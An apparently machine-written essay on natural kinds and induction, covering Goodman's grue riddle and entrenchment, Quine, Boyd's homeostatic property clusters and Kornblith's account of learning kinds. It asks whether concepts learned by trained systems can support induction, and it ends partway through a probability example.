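# Natural Kinds and Induction with Concepts That Have No History of Human Use

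## Why past use cannot vouch for a new concept

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from the copper wires tested so far to all copper. How well it works depends on how the reasoner groups things. Someone who knows the melting point of one sample of zinc can expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature, but knowing the melting point of one white object reveals almost nothing about other white objects. Philosophers call a grouping like zinc a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains the term as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than what people want or do, and it lists support for induction among the features that philosophers often expect of such kinds.

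Most of the concepts that philosophers discuss have been in use for a long time, but one that a machine-learning system forms in training may have no history of use. Whether to trust predictions made with it depends on what makes any concept fit for induction. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) famously answered that a record of past use does. He proposed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to solve a puzzle he had devised.

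### The grue problem

Goodman noticed that the same pattern of inference can be good in one case and worthless in another. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) points out that the two inferences have the same form. The difference must therefore lie elsewhere, most plausibly in the predicates, the descriptive terms such as "conducts electricity" and "is a third son".

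To show how hard that difference is to find, Goodman invented the predicate *grue*. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) gives students a version in which a gemmologist has examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. For some future date, say the start of 2050, a thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

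Emerald 1 is green, and the gemmologist examined it before 2050, so it is also grue. The same holds for every stone up to emerald 1,000. If "grue" replaced "green" on every line of the notebook, every line would still be true. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, then "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" gain equal support. But for a stone dug up in 2051, the first generalisation implies that it will be green, and the second that it will be grue, which means blue for a stone that nobody examined before 2050.

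So the same thousand observations support two predictions that cannot both be true. No emerald changes colour under either hypothesis, and the two disagree only about stones that nobody has looked at. Observing more emeralds before 2050 will not help us choose between them, because each new green stone is an instance of both. Other dates and colours yield an unlimited number of further rivals.

Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on the language one starts from. Goodman used this point to answer most people's first objection to "grue", that it is a cheat because its definition mentions a date and the meaning of "green" does not. He defined a partner word, *bleen*: a thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a date to define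 "green", which they would explain as "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Either pair of words can be defined using the other pair and a date.

Nobody concludes from this that the 2051 emerald is as likely to be blue as green, but it is hard to say what is wrong with predicting blue when both predictions rest on the same observations and the same logic.

### Entrenchment

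A predicate is *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and Goodman wanted a rule for classifying other predicates. He thought it was impossible to prove that the predicates the rule selected would keep supporting accurate predictions, so he did not seek such a proof. In his view, people justify rules of inference by adjusting both the rules and the inferences they accept until the two agree. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium.

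Goodman's rule relies on past use. Each predicate has a *projection history*, the record of its use in inductive predictions that people actually made. Its *entrenchment* measures how much of this history it has, including the history of any other predicate that applies to exactly the same things. Entrenchment is used only to decide between conflicting hypotheses that are each supported (they have some positive instances), unviolated (they have no counterinstances) and unexhausted (some cases remain to be examined). The hypothesis with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other, provided that the rest of its vocabulary is at least as well entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible if it passes the three tests and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses pass and nothing overrides either, Goodman calls both nonprojectible, and nobody may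 rely on either.

This gives the right result for the emeralds. Both hypotheses are about emeralds, so they tie on the first half. People have made predictions using "green" for centuries and almost none using "grue", so the green hypothesis wins.

The rule is easy to apply to a concept no human has ever used if the concept picks out the same things as a familiar word. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things, so the new concept inherits the word's whole record of use. The hard case is a concept that picks out a class nobody has picked out before. In an invented medical example, doctors give a drug to patients with a certain diagnosis, and all of them so far have recovered. A trained system groups patients by a pattern across forty blood measurements, one that medicine has no name for. Some patients with other diagnoses had the pattern and took the drug, and none of them recovered. Will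 the drug work for a new patient who has both the diagnosis and the pattern?

Both hypotheses have support and neither has a counterinstance, but they make conflicting predictions about this patient. "Recovers" and "does not recover" are equally familiar, so the choice depends on the diagnosis and the pattern. The rule favors the diagnosis because it has a long projection history and the pattern has none. It would do so whether the pattern was an accident of the hospital's record-keeping or followed the chemistry that determines whether the drug works.

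A new concept can be projectible without any record of use if no entrenched rival conflicts with it. Goodman also refined the theory so that a predicate can inherit some entrenchment from one it derives from. And if the patient takes the drug and fails to recover, the old hypothesis has a counterinstance and is eliminated. But the new concept then prevails only after the prediction that mattered has gone wrong.

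Goodman would have objected to calling a concept "good" if the rule passes over it. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, collects the passages in which Goodman held that goodness comes from use. In them he says that the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones", and that people first hit on them through "chance choices sanctified by habit". The position is consistent, but it is hard to square with the fact that every entrenched predicate was new once. The first people to project "conducts electricity" had no record of past use to go on. Unless the whole practice of relying on entrenched predicates rests on luck, they had reasons for trusting this one over the alternatives. Those reasons were not facts about its history, and the same sort of reason might be available for a new concept today.

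Dorst's thesis challenges the idea that we can tell which classes are entrenched by checking which words people have used. That seems easier than finding out which classes matter in nature, but entrenchment belongs to classes, not words, so counting uses of "green" doesn't help unless we know which class people meant. Every object to which anyone has correctly applied the word so far was both green and grue, so the record of use fits either class. Pointing at examples does not help, because every example is an example of both. Explaining the word in other words only raises the same question about those words.

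Dorst argues that Goodman's own position rules out the obvious reply, which is that human minds are alike and that people who have seen a few green things go on to pick out the same things. Goodman had maintained that a shared disposition to pick out green things would have to respond to some feature of green things other than past use, and that there is no such feature. Appealing to one's own past use does not help either. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 meant *plus* all along, and not *quus*, a function that gives the same results for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Dorst thinks the question about "green" and "grue" is a special case of Kripke's.

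Dorst argues against Goodman on Goodman's own terms and leaves open whether anyone should accept them. Dorst concedes that it is not obvious that green and grue lack a distinguishing feature, since the reasoning meant to show this seems to apply equally to any two objects. But this concession does not help the entrenchment theory. If people latch on to green rather than grue because of some feature, that feature already separates the two predicates, and entrenchment is at best a sign of it. If there is no such feature, nobody can tell which class has the record of past use. Either way, past use is not the fundamental difference between the predicates, and a concept without a past is worse off than "green" only if it lacks whatever "green" had to begin with.

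### Quine on similarity and kinds

W. V. Quine thought there was such a feature. In "Natural Kinds" (1969) he proposed that projectible predicates are the ones that pick out kinds, and that things belong to a kind because they are similar. On this view, two green emeralds support an induction because they are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue.

The proposal also addresses an older puzzle from Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to confirm that ravens are black. Following Quine, the course handout *Natural kinds* (2016) presents this as a special case of Goodman's riddle. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens, such as leaves and prime numbers, do not. A predicate can therefore be projectible even if its negation is not.

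Quine admitted that similarity is a shaky foundation. It can't be defined by counting shared properties, so that *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c* if it shares more properties with *b*. If every set of things corresponds to a property, any two things share endlessly many, and the count is useless. If only some sets correspond to properties, we need to know which ones, and that was the original question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine regarded kind and similarity as "substantially one notion" and did not expect to define either in terms of the other.

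Instead of a definition, Quine offered an explanation of why the human sense of similarity works as well as it does. Humans share with other animals an inborn tendency to find some things more alike than others. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to wrong expectations tended to die before reproducing, so the sense that survived fits the world at least roughly. Quine called it "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012). This inborn sense is only a starting point, because people find things of the same colour strikingly alike even though science has found no deep likeness among them. As a science matures, it replaces the animal sense of similarity with its own standards. Zoologists, for example, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor instead of how similar they look.

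Goodman replied that, up to now, a creature that projected grue would have done exactly as well as one that projected green, so selection cannot have favoured either. This argument holds only for versions of grue whose date is still to come. Selection would have worked against a creature whose expectations switched colour at some date in the past. Goodman does establish that a history of survival cannot by itself guarantee the next prediction, but Quine was explaining a success and had not promised a guarantee.

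Quine's account is a clear advance on Goodman's for new concepts. If science can correct inherited groupings, then a grouping with no past can be better than one with a long past, because of some relation it has to the world. Quine said little about what that relation is. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine wrote, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." Richard Boyd later tried to say more, arguing that good concepts are accommodated to causal structure, and Hilary Kornblith drew on psychology to explain how human learners form such concepts.

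### Learned concepts

A *learned concept* here means an internal state that a trained system uses to group cases and make predictions about them. For example, a neural network might be trained to predict from blood tests which patients will recover. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors on many past cases. The network may come to respond similarly to some patients and make similar predictions for them, in which case it has grouped them. Training does not require this grouping to match a word in any language, or anyone to know it exists.

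Such a system could end up with a concept that people lack. In the earlier example, a doctor cannot hold all forty blood measurements in mind at once, and a pattern may show up only across more patients than a doctor sees in a career. People also tend to keep the concepts they can teach one another, a constraint that a network doesn't have.

*Inductive Kinds*, a text on the philosopher John Pollock's website, gives an older and more transparent picture of concept formation. A reasoner places objects in a "quality space" according to the properties it believes them to have. When it notices that objects cluster in some region of the space, it opens a new "bucket" in memory, with a symbol attached, and uses the symbol to think about whatever it judges to be of that kind. This shows how a kind term can arise with no human user. But Pollock stipulates that the space contains only projectible properties.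 If grue and bleen were among its dimensions, the reasoner might find different clusters. Projectibility is what needs explaining, and the account assumes it for the properties used to form the new concept.

A system's own predictions cannot supply the missing history, even though it can make more of them in an afternoon than a profession makes in a century. Goodman's measure of entrenchment covers the practice of a human community. If it were extended to systems, one that projected grue a billion times before 2050 would entrench grue, but this would not make an emerald first examined in 2051 blue. Counting the system's predictions seems reasonable only if we assume that it made them with a sensible concept.

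Quine's explanation does not apply to the learned concept as it stands either, because natural selection shaped the human sense of similarity but not the network's. Training also selects, keeping what predicts well and discarding what does not, but it does so on one body of past cases. Goodman's point about selection still applies, because any grouping that agrees with the good one on all of those cases would have survived training equally well. If the pattern in the blood tests deserves to be projected to the next patient, something besides its users and its origins must be part of the reason.

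## Boyd's account: clusters held together by causes

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science who taught at Cornell University, thought the missing part was causal. On his account, a predicate is projectible if it picks out things whose properties go together because some causal process keeps them together. He proposed the idea in 1988, in an essay on moral realism, and developed it over the next three decades, mostly for scientific categories. It responds to a difficulty that John Locke ran into in the seventeenth century.

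### Locke's difficulty

Locke held that nature makes things alike or unlike, but people sort them into kinds. If people decide that "gold" means any heavy yellow metal that bends without breaking, those properties are the *nominal essence* of gold. Its *real essence* is the hidden structure that gives it those properties. Locke doubted that anyone could know enough about this structure to classify things by it.

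Boyd (1991) explains in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* why this leaves induction without support. Suppose that every sample of a substance K so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of its microstructure. We can expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have some reason to think that its microstructure is similar. If people drew the boundaries of K arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and even a sensible guess would need one.

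Locke noticed the problem, and in a few passages he advised people who knew natural substances well to define each kind by the properties they always found together in it. Boyd saw this advice as the start of the empiricist tradition about natural kinds. It suited empiricists because anyone can observe that properties occur together without claiming to know about unobservable structure. Boyd thought scientists go well beyond such observations, using theories about unobservable structure to decide which properties to project. He argued that their predictions are reliable because those theories are approximately true.

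### The definition

Boyd called his groupings *homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kinds*. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Boyd used the word, sometimes literally and sometimes as a metaphor, for whatever keeps a set of properties together. His fullest definition, in the 1999 essay "Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa", has eleven clauses. They are easiest to follow when applied to a biological species, the sort of case he had most in mind. The example here is the mallard, a common wild duck.

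An HPC kind starts with a family of properties that cluster contingently, meaning that they occur together in many cases although logic does not require it. Mallards have webbed feet, waterproof feathers, a flat bill and a habit of tipping forward to feed under water, but a bird could have the feet without the bill and involve no contradiction. The three sides and three angles of a triangle are not a cluster in Boyd's sense, because geometry requires them to occur together.

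At least typically, the properties must also cluster because some of them tend to bring about the others, because underlying processes tend to maintain them all, or for both reasons. Any such cause is a *sustaining mechanism*. Mallards mate mostly with other mallards, so they share a stock of genes, and those genes make their ducklings grow in similar ways. A duckling whose feathers soak up water is unlikely to live long enough to breed.

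Boyd needed this clause to answer Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher who thought that cluster kinds rest on mere family resemblance. Boyd quotes Hacking's claim that "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert". People chose the word "mallard", but mallards stay alike because they breed with one another, which people did not arrange.

When the properties occur together, they and their mechanisms must also produce effects that are important in theory or in practice. A mallard's feet, feathers and bill together let it live on a shallow pond, which explains where to find it and what it eats. Boyd counts the cluster as a natural kind because of this causal importance.

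Several of Boyd's clauses are about the word for a kind. People apply the term to the things in which most of the properties cluster, but nobody can work out its definition by reflecting on what it means. The definition consists of some or all of the properties and some or all of the mechanisms, and finding out which ones takes inquiry, which is often difficult and theoretical. Defining a mallard as a duck with a green head, for example, would exclude females, whose heads are brown. People can use the word without knowing the correct definition. Boyd wrote in 1991 that a term refers to a kind because of causal relations between the kind's members and people's use of the term. People could therefore talk about mallards for centuries without knowing about genes.

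The brown female is also a problem for the idea of clustering, because a green head and a brown one never occur together. Biologists call a species polymorphic if its members come in distinct forms. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* adapts Boyd's account to such species by replacing the loose idea of co-occurrence with one from information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one fact from another.

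The boundaries of an HPC kind can be vague. A thing may have only some of the properties, or only some of the mechanisms may operate in it, and how much each absence matters is again a question for theory, which sometimes has no answer. For example, mallards breed with American black ducks, and even all the facts and true theories about a hybrid duckling might not settle whether it is a mallard. This vagueness conflicts with a criterion for natural kinds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one kind should never shade smoothly into another. The chemical elements meet that criterion because no nucleus can have a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18.

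Boyd did not think scientists should settle the vague cases by definition. He stipulated that a much more precise term for an HPC kind would not serve as well. Suppose ornithologists ruled that a bird is a mallard if at least 90% of its ancestry is mallard. A bird at 89% and a bird at 91% would look and behave alike, so the distinction would explain nothing.

Finally, Boyd treated the cluster as something with a history that can change over time, not as a fixed list of properties. If mallards slowly lost the habit of migrating, whether everywhere or in only one region, they could still be the same kind, and "mallard" could keep the same definition even though the properties that qualify a bird for the name had changed.

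### Accommodation

Boyd also had to explain why using groupings that fit the definition leads people to true predictions. He called his explanation the accommodation thesis and illustrated it with sodium salts. Someone holds several of them in a flame, sees it turn yellow each time, and concludes that all sodium salts turn flames yellow. The conclusion is correct, though it rests on only a few trials.

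The conclusion is correct because heat lifts an outer electron of a sodium atom to a higher energy, and the atom gives off yellow light as the electron falls back. The same thing will happen with a sodium salt that nobody has tested. The experimenter may know nothing about electrons, but needed a word such as "sodium", which sorts substances by the feature that produces the colour, to reach the conclusion. Someone who thought of the same jars as "white powders on the top shelf" would have seen the same yellow flames and come to a false conclusion about the sugar.

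Boyd argues that people find true generalisations because they have fitted their concepts and habits of inference to the causes that make those generalisations true. He calls this fit *accommodation*. It requires knowing which inferences a concept supports, as well as having good concepts. For example, a chemist can use the concept "sodium" to predict flame colour, but it is a poor concept for predicting crystal shape. Table salt forms cubic crystals, but not every sodium salt does, because crystal shape depends on how all the atoms in the salt pack together.

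### The two conditions

Boyd turned the thesis into a test for whether a family of properties defines a kind. The test applies within a *disciplinary matrix*, his term for a family of inferential practices with shared concepts, such as chemistry or behavioural ecology. He stated it for all the kind terms of a matrix at once. For a single term *t* in a matrix M, the properties in a family F define the kind if two conditions hold:

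- Epistemic access: causal relations between the practices of M and structures in the world sustain a systematic tendency for what people in M say of *t* to be approximately true of the things that satisfy F.
- Accommodation: this tendency, together with the causal powers of the things that satisfy F, explains how the use of *t* helps people in M to identify generalisations that causes sustain and to find correct explanations.

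For the term "sodium", for example, the defining property is having eleven protons in the nucleus. Chemists' methods of purifying and testing substances connect their use of the word with atoms that have this property, so what they say about sodium is mostly true of those atoms. This gives them epistemic access. The eleven protons hold eleven electrons, the outermost only loosely, which explains both sodium's yellow flame and its violent reaction with water. The accommodation condition also holds, because this structure explains why chemists who think in terms of sodium make good predictions.

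A term can meet the first condition and fail the second. Everyone in the laboratory can tell what is on the top shelf and say true things about it, but being on the top shelf does not explain any success in chemistry. A difference can also have real effects while nobody has access to it. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons and therefore different weights, but no term in eighteenth-century chemistry tracked this difference.

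Richard Boyd and W. Christopher Boyd (2019) put the conditions more plainly in *Natural Kinds and Ceteris Paratis Generalizations*. People's uses of the term must reliably track whether the properties are present, and this must help to explain why the discipline succeeds, given the rest of its "inferential architecture". By that they mean all the ways the discipline's members get from evidence to conclusions. These include statistics and logic, but also rules of thumb, laboratory skills and trained judgments that nobody has written down.

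### Why kinds are relative to a discipline

The second condition concerns the successes of a particular practice, so a property family counts as a natural kind only relative to some disciplinary matrix. Boyd and Boyd test this idea on a chemical category that seems too artificial to be a natural kind.

Chemists assign each atom in a molecule an *oxidation state*, the charge the atom would have if every bond were purely ionic, with one atom taking the shared electrons completely. Real bonds are almost never purely ionic, and in many molecules they are far from it. When hydrogen adds to a carbon-carbon double bond, for example, the oxidation state of each carbon atom falls by one, but the electron density around it hardly changes. Chemists often call oxidation states a formalism. Locke's argument suggests that a category defined so conventionally should be useless for induction.

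Chemists routinely and successfully use oxidation states to make predictions. They know that iron is often in state +2 or +3 and rarely in +1 or +4, so they expect a compound with iron in one of the rare states to be hard to make. Lanthanides are usually in state +3. Compounds with a lanthanide in state +2 often give up an electron readily, and compounds with one in state +4 often take one, which helps chemists choose a reagent.

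According to Boyd and Boyd, this works because chemists have learned in which reactions a shared oxidation state indicates a similarity that matters, and what that similarity is, even if they could not spell out everything they know. They do not look for laws about all atoms in state +2, and if they treated all such atoms as alike, the category would stop being a natural one. Less artificial categories also depend on this kind of background knowledge. Knowing only that something is a compound of chromium tells a chemist little about how it will react, but it is informative when the chemist also knows the compound's structure and chromium's oxidation state in it.

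We therefore cannot judge whether a concept is fit for induction without considering the inferences people make with it. This does not mean that the members of a discipline can make a concept fit for induction by agreeing that it is. Whose practice should count is disputed, but on Boyd's account no practice determines which causes operate.

*Rethinking Natural Kinds, Reference and Truth* (Boyd 2021) makes accommodation the central idea and treats HPC kinds as one variety of natural kind. A classification qualifies as a natural kind if using it helps to fit a discipline's inferential architecture to the relevant causal structures, whether or not a single mechanism holds a cluster together. Oxidation states can therefore count as natural kinds, and the account also applies to disciplines outside science. However, this wider notion gives less guidance than the HPC account, because checking whether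 something qualifies means explaining a discipline's successes and working out what the concept contributed to them, rather than looking for a cluster and its mechanism.

The 2021 paper also develops Boyd's view of how a term comes to refer to a kind. He describes a process rather than a single act of naming. People use a term, find that some uses succeed and others fail, and adjust. Over time, their usage converges on the causal structures that explain their successes. Neither those structures alone nor anyone's explicit definition fixes what the term refers to.

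### Where projectibility comes from

On this account, it is reasonable to project a predicate when people's use of it goes along with certain properties, some mechanism keeps those properties together, and the same mechanism operates in unexamined cases. Some of the properties are then good evidence of the others, in new cases as well as old ones. None of these conditions concerns how often people have used the predicate, which is what entrenchment measures. "Grue" fails because no mechanism ties the colour of an emerald to the date on which someone first examines it, and it would still fail if people had used it for a thousand years.

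Boyd requires that a term have some use. His definition mentions a term that people apply, and both conditions concern what the members of a discipline do with it. But their tendency to say approximately true things with the term depends on how they are connected to the world, and it can exist in the first week of the term's use.

Boyd and Boyd point to three famous papers in synthetic chemistry that each introduced a way of making molecules. Miyaura and Suzuki's 1979 paper gave 14 examples, Katsuki and Sharpless's 1980 paper gave eight, and a 1981 paper by Evans and colleagues gave six. Readers took each method to apply to a great many untried molecules, and the work helped to win Suzuki and Sharpless Nobel Prizes. Boyd and Boyd call such generalisations true *ceteris paratis*, "with other things prepared". A chemist who adjusts the solvent, the temperature or the order of the steps will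 get the reaction to work on new molecules often enough to be useful, even if it fails most of the time. When the papers came out, nobody had a long record of predicting which molecules these procedures would work on.

A defender of Goodman could reply that there is still a record of past use, but it belongs to the discipline and not to the new concept. The reactions were new, but the readers belonged to an old discipline, and without its accumulated know-how they could not have guessed which adjustments to try. Boyd and Boyd themselves say that a geologist reading the same paper would not know what to do next. The 2021 paper strengthens the reply because it treats reference itself as the product of a long process.

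I think the reply is right about how chemists got their concepts but wrong about why those concepts work. Goodman holds that past use makes a predicate the right one to project. On Boyd's account, the past explains how people came to have concepts that fit the causes, and this fit explains why their predictions succeed. Concepts that came to fit the causes in some other way would work equally well. Without that fit, a long history of use doesn't make predictions reliable. Astrologers have predicted people's temperaments from "born under Gemini" for about two thousand years without success.

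Boyd offers no proof that would persuade a determined sceptic. Saying that the same mechanism operates in the next case already classes two processes together, and the sceptic can ask why that classification is better than some grue-like alternative. Boyd answers that there is no neutral starting point. In the 1991 paper he argues that all the basic methods of science depend on theory, including those for judging projectibility, so scientists must use what they already know about causes to decide which regularities to trust. This answer is workable for chemists, who know a great deal about causes, but less helpful to someone who has found a pattern in data and has no idea what produces it.

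### A worked example

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors test patients for four blood markers. Half of the patients have condition K. A patient with K has each marker with probability 0.9, and a patient without K has each with probability 0.1. Once we know whether a patient has K, we can't predict one marker any better by looking at the others, so K is the only reason the markers are correlated.

Before any tests, the probability that a patient has the fourth marker is 0.5. Now suppose that the first three tests come back positive. The probability of that result is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a patient with K and 0.1³ = 0.001 for a patient without it. Since K had a prior probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives:

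P(K, given three markers) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.9986

P(fourth marker, given three) ≈ 0.9986 × 0.9 + 0.0014 × 0.1 ≈ 0.90

The three positive results raise the probability of the fourth from 0.5 to about 0.90. Most of the gain comes from the first result, which raises it to 0.82, and the second raises it to 0.89. The prediction is this good even though K has no essential marker and about a third of patients with K lack at least one of the four. A vague cluster with imperfect members can therefore support strong inductions. The calculation doesn't depend on how long anyone has known about K, so it would be just as accurate the day after K was discovered.

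Now take a different population with no such condition. The four markers are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. A researcher building a database from this population wants clear-cut cases, so she keeps everyone who has all four markers or none and discards most of the others.

| Markers present | Share of the population | Proportion she keeps | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
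| 4 | 6.25% | 100% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 25% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 25% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| 0 | 6.25% | 100% | 32.8% |

The first clinic would also find the figures in the last column among its own patients. In both the database and the clinic, 90% of the people who have the first three markers have the fourth. But in the wider population, someone with the first three markers has a 50% chance of having the fourth, the same as if the three results were unknown.

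Boyd's account explains the difference. In the clinic, K produces the markers in each patient's body and will do so in the next patient's. In the second case, only the researcher's selection holds the markers together, and it has no effect on anyone's blood, so predictions from the cluster hold only for the next person she admits to the database. Someone who followed Locke's advice to define kinds by the properties people find together would choose the same cluster from either set of records. An empiricist can correctly answer that the correlations that matter are those in the population, not the database. But then we need a reason to expect the population to resemble the database, and a mechanism at work in both would provide one.

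We cannot tell from the records which case we are in, because each combination of markers is as common in one case as in the other. For example, learning one marker removes about 0.32 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about another, whether or not K exists. More records of the same sort would make these figures more precise, but someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after a million more.

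People from outside the database are far more informative. If K is real and equally common everywhere, 36.5% of them will have the first three markers. If the selection alone produced the cluster, only 12.5% will. One outsider with those three markers therefore shifts even odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of K. If she also has the fourth, the odds rise to about 5 to 1, and if she lacks it, they fall to about 3 to 5.

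This test works only if the outsiders escaped the selection, and we can't know whether they did without knowing how the selection worked. A doctor who knew that a failing liver releases all four substances into the blood would have good reason to believe in K without testing any outsiders, but she would have learned about the liver from physiology, not from the database.

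## Kornblith's account: why a learner can find natural kinds

The doctor who suspected a failing liver already knew some physiology. A small child knows nothing about genes or breeding, yet soon after seeing a first duck has sensible expectations about other ducks. In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), the American philosopher Hilary Kornblith tried to explain how this is possible. He thinks the theory of knowledge should draw on the sciences, and his book combines Boyd's account of kinds with experiments on how people think.

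The two main parts of the book are titled "What Is the World That We May Know It?" and "What Are We That We May Know the World?" Kornblith answers the first question by saying that the world contains stable clusters of properties, bound together by causes. He answers the second by saying that human minds expect such clusters and reason in ways that work well where they exist. He needs both answers because our inferences would go wrong if the world had no such clusters, or if we sorted animals by something irrelevant, such as the day of the week on which we first saw them.

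### Why kinds make the world easier to learn about

Suppose animals could differ in ten yes-or-no features. If the features combined freely, there would be 1,024 equally common sorts of animal, and knowing nine features of an animal would not help predict the tenth. If only four of the combinations were stable, knowing two well-chosen features might be enough to infer the other eight. Kornblith thinks the real world is like the second case. In a passage Sankey quotes in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, he argues that if properties did not cluster, any set of properties could occur with any other.

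Kornblith's evidence for natural kinds is the success of science. He argues that if the categories of mature sciences merely grouped things by appearances that interest people, it would be "utterly miraculous" that predictions made with them keep coming true. Howard Sankey compares this with the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous. Both are inferences to the best explanation, which accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Kornblith's argument gives a good reason to believe in kinds, but it cannot explain how beginners find them, because they have no mature science to consult.

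### Children's expectation of hidden structure

For that, Kornblith turned to psychology. In the decade before his book appeared, psychologists had begun to test what young children expect of kinds. Gelman's *Childhood Essentialism* (2025) reviews these experiments and later research. In one experiment, a child learns a fact about a flamingo, which the experimenter calls a bird, and a different fact about a bat. The child then sees a blackbird that looks more like the bat, hears that it is a bird, and has to say which fact is true of it. Children tend to choose the fact about the flamingo. In another, children hear about a rabbit raised from birth among monkeys that never sees another rabbit. They expect it to prefer carrots to bananas and to be good at hopping. Ahn et al. (2001) describe a similar finding, in which children expected a calf raised with pigs to moo and have a straight tail.

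Gelman reports that children have many such intuitions by age four or five. They think that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine, and that a dog without its insides could not bark. By seven or eight they also deny that a raccoon can turn into a skunk, while younger children are more easily swayed by a change in appearance. Psychologists call this outlook *essentialism*, the belief that members of a category share an underlying quality that makes them what they are. The belief is a placeholder, because the child has little idea what the quality is.

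The experiments are better evidence that children can use kinds than that they can find them. The child in the flamingo experiment hears the word "bird" from a trusted adult, so someone else has already formed the category. Gelman notes that children who have to form a category on their own usually rely on superficial cues such as shape. Their expectation of hidden structure helps them a great deal once they have a good category, but they get many of their categories from other people.

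People also apply this expectation to race and caste, where the supposed inner nature does not exist. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically alike than two people of different races, which is false. Even for animals, the belief is not quite true. A species has no inherent property that is identical in all its members, and on Boyd's account its boundaries can be vague, but children think that the boundaries of animal kinds are sharp. This inaccurate belief is still useful, because rabbits are alike enough that children who believe in a rabbit essence make good predictions about them.

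Kornblith thinks that the bias is innate. Researchers have found that children in very different societies essentialise animals, which supports him, although the social categories that children essentialise vary with where they grow up. Boyer (2000), in *Natural Epistemology or Evolved Metaphysics*, argues from developmental evidence that children have separate intuitive principles, each specific to a category of things, rather than one general tendency to look for underlying properties. If so, a child who is good at learning about animals need not be good at learning about minerals, and Kornblith's explanation has to be made separately for each domain.

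### Noticing what goes together

A learner who receives no labels has to notice which properties occur together. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, summarise research suggesting that people are often poor at this, for example when judging whether redheads are hot-tempered.

Kornblith acknowledges that people do badly when they have to assess one correlation in isolation, but he finds good news in work by the psychologist Dorrit Billman. Each property of a natural kind is correlated with many others, and Billman built a computer model of a learner that exploits this. The model predicts one feature from another, checks the prediction, and focuses more on features that have led to correct predictions.

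A calculation shows why this helps. Ten features make 45 pairs. If five of the features form a cluster, 10 of the 45 pairs are correlated, so a learner who picks a pair at random has a 22% chance of finding a correlation. Once it has found one, it can concentrate on the 16 other pairs that include either of those two features. Six of these are correlated, so its chance rises to 38%. If only one pair were correlated, finding it would take longer and would not lead to other correlations.

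Later experiments found the same pattern in people. Billman and Knutson (1996), in *Unsupervised Concept-Learning and Value Systematicity*, tested how people learn correlations by observation and found that, in the words of their subtitle, "a complex whole aids learning the parts". The experiment in *Learning the internal structure of novel categories* gave people two invented categories with the same core of features, which every member had. The other features formed clusters in one category and were scattered at random in the other. People learned the core better in the category with clusters.

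So people seem to be good at detecting correlations in the circumstances where kinds produce them. But a learner can notice a cluster without knowing why it exists. A learner with Billman's strategy would have found the cluster of blood markers as quickly in the researcher's database as in the clinic's records. If it also assumed that every tight cluster had a hidden cause in the patients' bodies, it would be wrong about the one in the database.

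### Why small samples can be enough

Kornblith's boldest claim concerns a habit that psychologists had treated as a plain mistake. People expect even a tiny sample to resemble the population it comes from, a belief that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky jokingly called the "law of small numbers". Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 would have more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. Most people said that such days would be equally common at both. In fact they make up about 30% of days at the small hospital and 12% at the large one, because percentages vary more in small samples.

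Kornblith opens his chapter on inference with a list of such findings, then repeats a question that a colleague put to two of the psychologists: "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?" He answers that a rule of inference can work well for natural kinds even if it works badly for births. All copper conducts electricity, so someone who draws that conclusion after testing one piece will do as well as someone who tests a thousand.

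Suppose an explorer comes across an unfamiliar species of bird. For 90% of traits, either all members of a species have the trait or none do, with equal probability. For the other 10%, the proportion that has the trait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the first bird has blue feet, how likely is the second to have them?

Uniform and variable traits were equally likely to produce a blue-footed first bird, so the probability that the trait is uniform is still 0.9. If it is uniform, the second bird is certain to match. If it is variable, the probability of a match is 2/3, by a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace: when every proportion is equally likely at the start and the first *n* cases all have a trait, the next has it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Therefore:

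P(second bird has blue feet) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.97

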